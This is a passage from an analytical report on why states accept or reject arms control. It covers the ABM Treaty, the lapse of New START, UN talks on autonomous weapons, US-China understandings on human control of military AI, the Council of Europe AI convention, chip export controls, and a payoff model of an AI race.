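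In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over money for Safeguard's first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. After such a close vote, Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get twelve sites any time soon, so they began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to the same small number of sites that Congress would fund at home. In April 1970 the United States proposed a limit of one or two sites each, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea.

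That summer, debate in the Senate suggested that Congress might pay for more sites after all. The Pentagon then demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that Moscow would accept only equal numbers, and the treaty allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one.

Laird and Packard valued missile defence throughout, but they were willing to limit it when they thought they could not build it anyway, and became less willing when they thought they could. This is unusually good evidence that stakes matter, because it comes from before the signing.

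They also made sure the limit did not have to be permanent. The treaty allowed some testing, permitted research on new kinds of defence, and had an exit clause like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters of stability got restrictions at once and hoped they would be permanent, while supporters of advantage expected to build a better system later. In the 1980s, disarmament campaigners also came to value the treaty because they thought deep cuts in missiles would be easier if neither side had a shield.

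By the late 1990s, many of those who wanted arms control to give the United States a military advantage thought missile defense technology was ready, and they worried about the small missile forces of countries such as North Korea. President Bill Clinton tried to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but Russia refused. In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty. Maurer suggests that those who had wanted an advantage had intended the treaty to end this way.

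His account explains the American decision better than the Soviet one, because there is much less evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted. It also suggests that the method may be hard to copy. An agreement can win over hawks by letting their country leave once it is ready to compete, but a rival that foresees this has less reason to sign.

### When a rival becomes harder to read

Congress opened the way to the ABM Treaty by changing what the US government could expect to build. Political change can also affect how a rival sees a state. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that domestic upheaval makes arms control more likely because other states become less sure what to expect. By upheaval she means events that could alter foreign policy, such as a new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest.

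A rival does not have to believe that the new leader is friendlier. It only has to become less confident in its old judgement, and its response depends on what that judgement was:

- States that already trusted each other may have relied on informal restraint. When one becomes less predictable, the other hedges by asking for a written agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.
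- States that expected each other to cheat had no agreement. Once there is a real chance that the other side will comply, a deal may be worth the risk, but only with intensive inspection.

Some invented payoffs show how this could work. Suppose an unmonitored deal is worth 10 if the rival complies and −20 if it cheats. With light monitoring, the values are 9.5 and −12.5, and with intensive monitoring they are 8 and −7. Having no deal is worth 0. The table gives the average payoff at different levels of confidence.

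| Chance that the rival will comply | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 7.25 | Informal restraint |
| 80% | 4 | 5.1 | 5 | Light monitoring |
| 50% | −5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Intensive monitoring |
| 10% | −17 | −10.3 | −5.5 | No deal |

Two friendly states start to want a lightly monitored agreement when each one's confidence that the other will comply falls from 95 to 80 percent. If that confidence rises from 10 to 50 percent between two hostile states, they become willing to try an intensively monitored agreement, even though each thinks the other is as likely to cheat as to comply.

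Vaynman tests the theory with a dataset of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She defines arms control broadly, so the dataset includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles. She compares pairs of states that reached agreements with pairs that did not. One set of statistical models estimates whether a pair will sign an agreement, and another estimates how much monitoring the pair will choose.

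The project began as a dissertation, *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2014), which covered agreements from 1816 to 2007. It found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences. The effect on monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relations, as the theory predicts.

The book's case studies illustrate both paths. Relations between India and Pakistan thawed modestly in the 1990s, and both countries changed governments before signing the 1999 Lahore Declaration, which relied on light measures such as advance notice of missile tests. Egypt and Israel fought a war in 1973. After food riots in Egypt and the election of a new Israeli government in 1977, they took a larger risk with their 1979 peace treaty, which created demilitarised zones under outside supervision. The INF Treaty also followed the second path, after the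 upheaval of Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power.

Upheaval and real policy changes are hard to separate in these cases. Gorbachev made American officials less certain about Soviet intentions, but he also wanted deep cuts and made large concessions to get them. A theory based on his aims would predict the same treaty. Vaynman responds that governments rarely know at the time what a new leader wants, so they have to act on the possibility of change. The statistical findings help separate upheaval from policy change because they cover many leaders who were not reformers.

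Governments change constantly, but states have made only about 225 arms control agreements in three centuries, so most political openings must end without one. A light agreement may not achieve much either. India and Pakistan, for example, were fighting at Kargil within months of signing the Lahore Declaration.

Fearon's model suggests that upheaval might also help because leaders who expect circumstances to change soon have less to gain by holding out for perfect terms. But they also have less reason to keep their promises, which would make inspection more important.

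### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It did not cover warheads in storage or shorter-range weapons. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and the two exchanged data twice a year.

The inspections ended long before the limits did. Both governments paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to stay within the numerical limits. The United States then stopped sharing its own data. Each government could still count the other's missile silos and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile.

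The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits while the two sides worked on a replacement. Donald Trump turned the offer down and did not try to negotiate a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by a group that campaigns for such treaties. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that included China.

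China has rejected three-way nuclear negotiations with the United States and Russia since 2019. A Chinese spokesman called the idea unreasonable and unrealistic, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) reports, and Beijing proposed a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*.

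When Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set out no steps towards limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked China to stop building weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. This could signal flexibility, but Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports that China still insists on the cuts. In early December the three countries were not negotiating any limits.

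Washington and Moscow also valued the weapons in 2010, so their value alone cannot explain this outcome. The collapse of inspections made the treaty much less useful, but it does not seem to have been the immediate obstacle, since Putin was offering to keep the limits and the main American objection was that China was not included.

Relative position is a better explanation. Capping warheads at current levels would lock in China's inferiority, much as the Baruch Plan would have locked in the Soviet Union's. An equal cap near American and Russian levels would let China build several thousand more warheads. A treaty with Russia alone became less attractive to the United States as China's arsenal grew.

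Agreement looks more feasible where relative position matters less. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China could all voluntarily observe New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would give up very little, because it would probably stay below the ceiling even if it loaded every launcher it has. The same article considers advance notice of missile launches one of the more feasible steps. Russia already has agreements on this with the United States and China, and China has voluntarily warned the United States of two tests.

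Collusion may explain why the three leaders could promise to discuss proliferation, which mainly concerns other countries' weapons. Vaynman's theory is harder to apply. Trump's return to office in 2025 made American policy less predictable, which under the theory should have made an agreement more likely, but one failure to reach agreement does not disprove a claim about likelihood. Xi and Putin have each been in power for well over a decade, so Washington has had little reason to revise its view of either. If Washington did risk a deal with China, the theory implies that it would want intensive inspection.

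Fearon's argument applies if both sides expect their position to improve. China's arsenal is growing, and the United States plans a large missile defence system called Golden Dome. In May 2026 Russia and China jointly complained that the system threatened strategic stability, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*. Each side may therefore be waiting for a stronger position. But China may not want a limit at all, and its refusals to negotiate would look the same in either case. If China's arsenal approaches the size of the American one, the two explanations will be easier to tell apart, because a government that had only been holding out for equal terms should then be ready to negotiate.

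## Which uses of AI leading powers will limit

No leading power has accepted a binding limit written specifically for military AI. Proposals for such limits usually cover one narrow use at a time, but powers may still reject a narrow limit if the use is valuable enough. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not affect hospitals, banks or most military software, yet it could deprive an army of a weapon it expects to need in its next war.

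The table compares autonomous weapons, human control over the use of force, and civil uses of AI. Human control has two rows because a nuclear launch and an ordinary military operation raise different problems.

| Use of AI | Value to leading powers | Clarity of the proposed rule | Ease of checking | Legal form by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that select and attack targets | High and rising | Disputed: states disagree over how much human control to require | Hard, since the difference may lie in software | Mandate to draft an instrument by 2028, legal nature open |
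| Launching nuclear weapons without a human decision | Very low | Clear for the launch decision, less so for warning and communications systems | Very hard from outside | Nonbinding US-China statement, 2024 |
| Starting major military actions without a human | Low, on the narrowest reading | Vague: "major" and "involved" have no agreed meaning | Very hard from outside | Nonbinding US-China understanding, 2026 |
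| Civil uses that affect people's rights | High economic value, but the treaty leaves states wide discretion | Broad principles | Easier, since courts and the people affected can often see the results | Treaty open for signature since 2024, not yet in force |

The ratings of value are rough. For autonomous weapons, the rating relies on what governments were buying and planning before they took a position.

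### The CCW talks on autonomous weapons

The parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At their Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, a majority wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, which few other states supported.

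Since then the parties have agreed on three mandates, each a little more ambitious than the last:

- In 2021 they decided to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" over ten days of meetings.
- In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", by consensus and without prejudging its nature, as United Nations (2025) records.
- In November 2026 they asked the experts to "elaborate" an instrument, again by consensus, during 2027 and 2028. The experts will recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take, which could be a binding protocol to the CCW or a text with no legal force.

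The parties have therefore made some progress on content while repeatedly postponing the decision on whether the result will bind anyone.

Supporters of a treaty had reason to hope for more in 2026. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March, partly because a group of African states joined. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript of their chair's speech to a preparatory meeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the Seventh Review Conference launch negotiations on binding rules.

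The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia's procedural objections forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and delegates reached a compromise only after negotiating through the night into Saturday 21 November. The chair, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, Yeni Şafak reports. The procedural disputes also kept the parties from conducting the formal review of the convention for which they had met.

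Reports give very different figures for how many states want binding rules because they count different things. Stop Killer Robots (2026), published by an international campaign for a treaty, counts over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text (66 of them CCW parties), more than 95 that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference, and about 130 that support one in principle.

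In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Support has hardly changed since the committee's first vote on the subject in 2023, when 164 states were in favour, five were against and eight abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. But the resolutions have become more demanding. The 2023 resolution asked only for a report and for states' views, while a 2025 resolution, which 156 states supported according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), called for work on the draft "with a view to future negotiations". None of these resolutions is binding, and a state can vote for negotiations without intending to accept the outcome.

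### Who opposed a treaty

Russia led the opposition at the 2026 conference. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the talks, while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States still opposed a binding treaty, as did Israel.

China's position is harder to interpret. In 2021 it supported a ban only on the use of autonomous weapons, which would have let it develop and stockpile them. It abstained in the 2023 UN vote. At the 2026 conference it was among the states that supported a new protocol or said they were ready for one. This is weak evidence of what China would sign, because Russia and the United States were likely to block a protocol, so China could support one with little risk of being bound by it.

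Several other countries that develop AI weapons also preferred a nonbinding agreement. RBC-Ukraine and Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which both draw on *The Guardian*, name South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among them. But both articles say that European and NATO countries supported a new protocol or were ready for one, so it is unclear where France and Germany stood.

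### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how to fight wars, already covers such weapons. The law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

The United States made this case in a paper before the conference, according to the Bulgarian article *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, which cites a *Newsweek* report. It proposed that the experts spend five years on a nonbinding instrument, which governments could adopt and update faster as the technology changes. It argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, since only the states that ratified it would have to follow the new rules, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or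 excessively harmful. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, could help soldiers apply the law and reduce the danger to civilians.

The International Committee of the Red Cross agrees that existing law applies but doubts that armed forces can reliably follow it with some autonomous weapons. Anews explains that whoever activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. If commanders cannot predict or limit an attack's effects, they have trouble judging whether it would cause disproportionate harm. The Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

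The two positions partly overlap. An autonomous system that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, could remain legal under the Red Cross proposal if its effects were predictable. The American argument about accuracy is strongest for such systems but does little to address the concern about unpredictable weapons. The main dispute is over weapons that target people, which the Red Cross would ban even if they worked as intended.

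If existing law already prohibited everything that a new protocol would, the United States would give up very little by accepting the protocol. Its resistance suggests that it expects new rules to go further. Alternatively, the United States may fear that its own lawyers would apply a treaty strictly while Russia ignored it. A treaty could then put the United States at a considerable disadvantage even if the rules were no stricter than the ones it already follows.

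### What armed forces would give up

The evidence on military spending is clearer, and much of it predates the conference. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September 2026, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Straits Times). The United States last created a new command in 2019, for space. The new one should start work in late 2027, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026).

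The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative. In October Hegseth said the department also wanted roughly $50 billion in one-time funding to expand autonomous and robotic systems, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). He expected the armed forces to handle hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems within the year and eventually millions. These weapons can be very cheap. The Army has said that $1 billion will buy about 340,000 small drones, or less than $3,000 each.

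Such figures overstate spending on autonomous weapons in the strict sense, because many drones have a human operator who chooses the target. The $53.6 billion also includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, compared with $4.5 billion for what the Pentagon calls collaborative autonomy. But Antena 3's *Pentagonul vrea 54 de miliarde de dolari pentru drone autonome* reports that the request would increase funding for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group more than a hundredfold. It also describes a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had tried to stop the department from using its model in fully autonomous lethal weapons.

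The war in Ukraine helps explain the interest in autonomous weapons. Drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties there. Most have a human operator, but an enemy can jam the operator's radio link. A drone that can finish an attack by itself is less vulnerable to this. Autonomy also lets one soldier direct many drones.

The American and Russian delegations worked to protect this freedom. According to RBC-Ukraine, they spent about 15 hours amending the text in talks in Geneva before the conference, and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Such a check would have slowed every attack and been impossible whenever the link to the operator was down.

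Armies could replace blinding lasers with dazzlers, but they have no obvious substitute for the speed and jamming resistance of autonomous weapons. Campaigners say that in a few cases armed forces have already used drones that can strike independently, though such use is not yet widespread, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If Watts is right that armies rarely give up weapons they have built into their operations, a ban will become harder to reach during the two years the experts have been given.

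States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the countries investing most would probably not take part.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China have found it easier to agree that humans should stay in charge of nuclear weapons than to agree on the dangers of runaway AI. The two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023, but a second meeting, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. Participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to restrict a capability as a trap.

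Even so, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru that November, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. The *Los Angeles Times* describes this more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

The difference matters because command and control includes the sensors that warn of an attack, the software that interprets their data and the networks that carry orders, as well as the decision to launch. A government could use AI in all of these systems and still leave the final decision to a person. That person might have only a few minutes to judge an AI system's warning, so the narrower promise does not remove the danger of a launch based on a machine's mistake.

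A leader who promises to keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons gives up almost nothing, since few leaders would want to hand it to a machine. The wider rule would constrain leaders more, and nuclear powers have been less willing to accept it. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

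The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution. They are six of the nine nuclear-armed states, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. China did not vote against it. The rule's scope may explain some of the opposition, but the resolution also included language looking forward to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which most nuclear powers would have disliked in any resolution.

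### The 2026 understanding on major military actions

Donald Trump and Xi went beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two months after they had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The American account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the understanding on television the next day. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he put it in three ways:

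- Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These commitments are quite different. The first would apply to a drone choosing a single target, while the third would allow a general to order an offensive and leave the rest to machines.

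China's official news agency, Xinhua, was less specific. It reported that Xi proposed cooperating to reduce AI's security risks and keep the technology "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In that statement, Xinhua did not mention military operations or say what the two men had agreed. In Geneva the same week, the United States said the leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but it still would not support a binding treaty.

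TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human has to do. It could matter a great deal whether an officer must review each target or can approve a list of a thousand at once.

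On its narrowest reading, the understanding would not restrict autonomous weapons. By definition, a person activates an autonomous weapon before it selects a target, so a human is involved in launching every attack. The United States could deploy millions of them without breaking this promise. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the two countries' competition over AI.

If the two governments give up so little by making these promises, the claim that low stakes lead to binding agreements does not explain why the promises are not in a treaty. The difficulty of verification may be part of the reason. An outsider can see that a missile has been launched but not whether a person or a program gave the order, and even an inspector who examined the software could not be sure that nobody would change it later. But states signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any inspections,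 so this difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

A simpler reason is that a treaty would take effort to negotiate and ratify but would add little when neither side intends to break the rule. The low stakes that make a binding agreement possible also make it less useful. Governments may care more about whether the rule is legally binding if faster weapons pressure them to let machines decide, but by then they would also have more to lose by accepting the limit.

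### Summits and declarations on military AI

Leading powers have sometimes declined to endorse even nonbinding texts. In February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain, hosted by the Netherlands. The United States launched a separate political declaration on military AI that year, which dozens of countries endorsed, but China and Russia did not. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries supported a more specific "blueprint for action", but China declined. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

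The United States had also voted against a 2025 General Assembly resolution on military AI, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Its main practical step was to arrange informal discussions in Geneva.

It is hard to see what the United States would have given up by taking part in informal discussions, so stakes alone do not easily explain this vote. American officials may have feared that the discussions would lead to demands for binding rules. The change of government probably mattered too. The Biden administration had promoted international declarations on military AI, while Sullivan recalled that the incoming Trump team took a much more laissez-faire view. The military value of AI did not fall and then rise between 2023 and 2025, so a theory based on stakes also has to account for leaders judging the same stakes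 differently.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments have made the most legal progress on civil uses of AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Legal scholars regard it as the first binding international treaty on AI, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Its parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also take measures on matters such as transparency and accountability, but they can mostly choose which measures to take.

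How much a party has to do depends on who is using the AI and for what. Under Article 3 of the text, published by the Council of Europe (2024):

- A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf.
- For other private firms, it must "address risks and impacts", but it can do this either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It has to declare which it will do.
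- It need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law.
- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A police force that uses AI to identify suspects would normally fall under the convention, but an intelligence agency that uses the same software to look for foreign spies could be exempt. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) notes that, under the treaty's official commentary, the security exemption applies whatever type of organisation does the work. The exemption could therefore also cover a private contractor.

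The rule on private firms gives governments wide discretion. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to these firms, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The European Union will rely on its AI Act, a detailed law it had already adopted.

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts of the convention and found that negotiators reduced the level of protection, partly by deciding to regulate private firms only indirectly. They also chose a framework convention, which sets out general principles and leaves the details to each state. A preparatory study had recommended considering this form partly because more states would agree to be bound. Stoyanova argues that general wording does not necessarily make the obligations weak, since courts can interpret them in light of existing human rights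 law. The drafting sessions were confidential, so it is difficult to tell which governments asked for the changes.

In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions for national security and most private activity to limit the convention's effect. These exemptions also help to explain why the United States could sign it, since the convention does not cover American military AI and lets the US government decide how to deal with American technology companies.

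By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and the European Union, but not China or Russia. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three that are members.

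Portfolio, which draws on work by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests several reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, a legal review and new domestic laws. Once the convention is in force, its parties will also meet regularly to interpret it and monitor how each carries it out. This body will have no power to punish anyone, but over time it could narrow governments' freedom to regulate AI, which they may be wary of while their competitors stay outside the convention. A government that has signed can already present itself as a supporter of human rights in AI before ratifying. Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal.

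The European Union's ratification fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that states readily accept treaties requiring little change. The EU could ratify the convention first because its AI Act already covered much of what the convention requires. A country without such a law might have to make larger changes before it could ratify.

The convention would do little to limit frontier development even if every signatory ratified it. A company can spend months training a model before making it available, and the exemption for research and development would apply for most of that time.

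## What the United States and China would give up by limiting frontier AI

A limit on training the most capable AI models would hold back everything a stronger model could improve, including weapons, medicines and factories, while a ban on autonomous weapons would deprive an army of only one kind of weapon. The United States and China both expect a great deal from such models but want somewhat different things from them.

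### What each government hopes to gain

American leaders talk about AI as a race with one winner. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Donald Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". The theory is that the first AI able to improve itself would move permanently ahead of its rivals. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in spring 2026 that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they thought the race was winner-takes-all.

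Cyber power is the most immediate gain. That spring the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that people in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to get into government databases, banks and health systems. In November Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does, according to an Atlantic Council analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

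The economic hopes are just as large. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic has put the total market for its technology at $30 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the US economy. This is a figure for investors, not a forecast of growth, but it suggests how much people think a limit might cost.

China's government has put more effort into spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and other industries than into building the most capable model. Scott Kennedy, an expert on the Chinese economy, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Chinese see "multiple races" instead of one. If so, China would give up little by accepting a limit on the largest training runs, as long as it could keep using the models it already had.

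Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Joe Biden, doubts that China is holding back by choice. Leaders of top Chinese labs have complained publicly about their shortage of compute, and some have said they may never catch up. Their labs also have much less money. When OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, the leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion each. A government that can't reach the frontier yet may still want the option of reaching it later, which a permanent limit would remove.

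China also wants to stop depending on American chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, because China was building its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. The United States, in turn, depends on Chinese exports of rare earths and other critical minerals.

### Chip controls as evidence of the stakes

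Export controls are better evidence than officials' statements of how much the United States values AI. Officials can exaggerate, but the United States loses sales and risks retaliation when it imposes controls.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power they could not legally buy. Rented chips in other countries could account for a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

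The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for some American companies. Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

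The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to a press release from BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent had also spent September negotiating an AI incident channel with Beijing. The US government evidently saw no contradiction in talking to China about the dangers of AI while trying to slow China's progress in AI.

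Domestic politics may also have influenced the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting chips to China. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that many in Congress already thought the controls were too weak. Washington still licenses H200 sales to China, so it has not tried to cut China off completely. But successive administrations have restricted chip sales since 2022, which is hard to explain unless they care a lot about staying ahead.

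China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China could restore its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States by not renewing the ban's suspension, which was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

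### How shared danger changes the choice

The United States and China have more reason to stop developing frontier AI if it could harm everyone, including the country that wins the race. If only winning mattered, neither government would have much reason to stop. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the risk of shared harm affects their decision.

Suppose that each of two governments can race or hold back. Winning the race is worth 100, and losing it is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 60. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. But if anyone races, there is a probability q of a catastrophe that costs both sides 300 and leaves no prize. The average payoffs are then:

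- racing alone: 100(1 − q) − 300q = 100 − 400q
- both racing: 50(1 − q) − 300q = 50 − 350q
- holding back while the other races: −300q

A government that expects its rival to hold back will do the same only if 60 ≥ 100 − 400q, so q must be at least (100 − 60)/(100 + 300), or 10 percent.

| One government's payoff | q = 2% | q = 10% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races and the other holds back | 92 | 60 | 20 |
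| Both race | 43 | 15 | −20 |
| It holds back and the other races | −6 | −30 | −60 |

At 2 percent, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 43, although they would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoners' dilemma, so both would gain from a deal, but only if they could detect and punish cheating.

At 20 percent, a government that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat, because cheating would yield 20 instead of 60. But if it expects its rival to race, it will race too, because −20 is better than −60. It is therefore stable for both sides to hold back, and also for both to race. Each side needs assurance about the other, and with these numbers it should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that its rival will too.

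Suppose one government believes q is 2 percent and the other believes it is 20 percent. Without an enforceable deal, the less worried government will race whatever the other does. The other knows this, so it races too, even though it expects a loss.

The two could still make a deal with good inspection, because even the less worried government prefers 60 to 43. That changes if it also thinks it is ahead, since a government that puts q at 2 percent and its own chance of winning above about 67 percent would rather race than accept even a perfectly enforced limit. A government that puts q at 20 percent would prefer mutual restraint to racing a rival, whatever its chance of winning. So a leading power may need to be convinced of the danger before it will consider a limit, while a government that is behind might accept one on much weaker evidence.

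Evidence of danger can also make winning look more valuable, which could leave a government more eager to race than before. Mythos alarmed officials in both countries, but Remler says many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". If a demonstration like this doubled the value of winning from 100 to 200, the danger needed to make restraint stable would rise from 10 to 28 percent.

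The example assumes that the risk is the same whether one country races or both do. If a second racer raised the risk from 20 percent to more than about 31 percent, a government would do better by holding back even while its rival raced. When people argue that a country has to race because its rival will, they are usually claiming, in effect, that a second racer adds little danger.

### What published models of AI races assume

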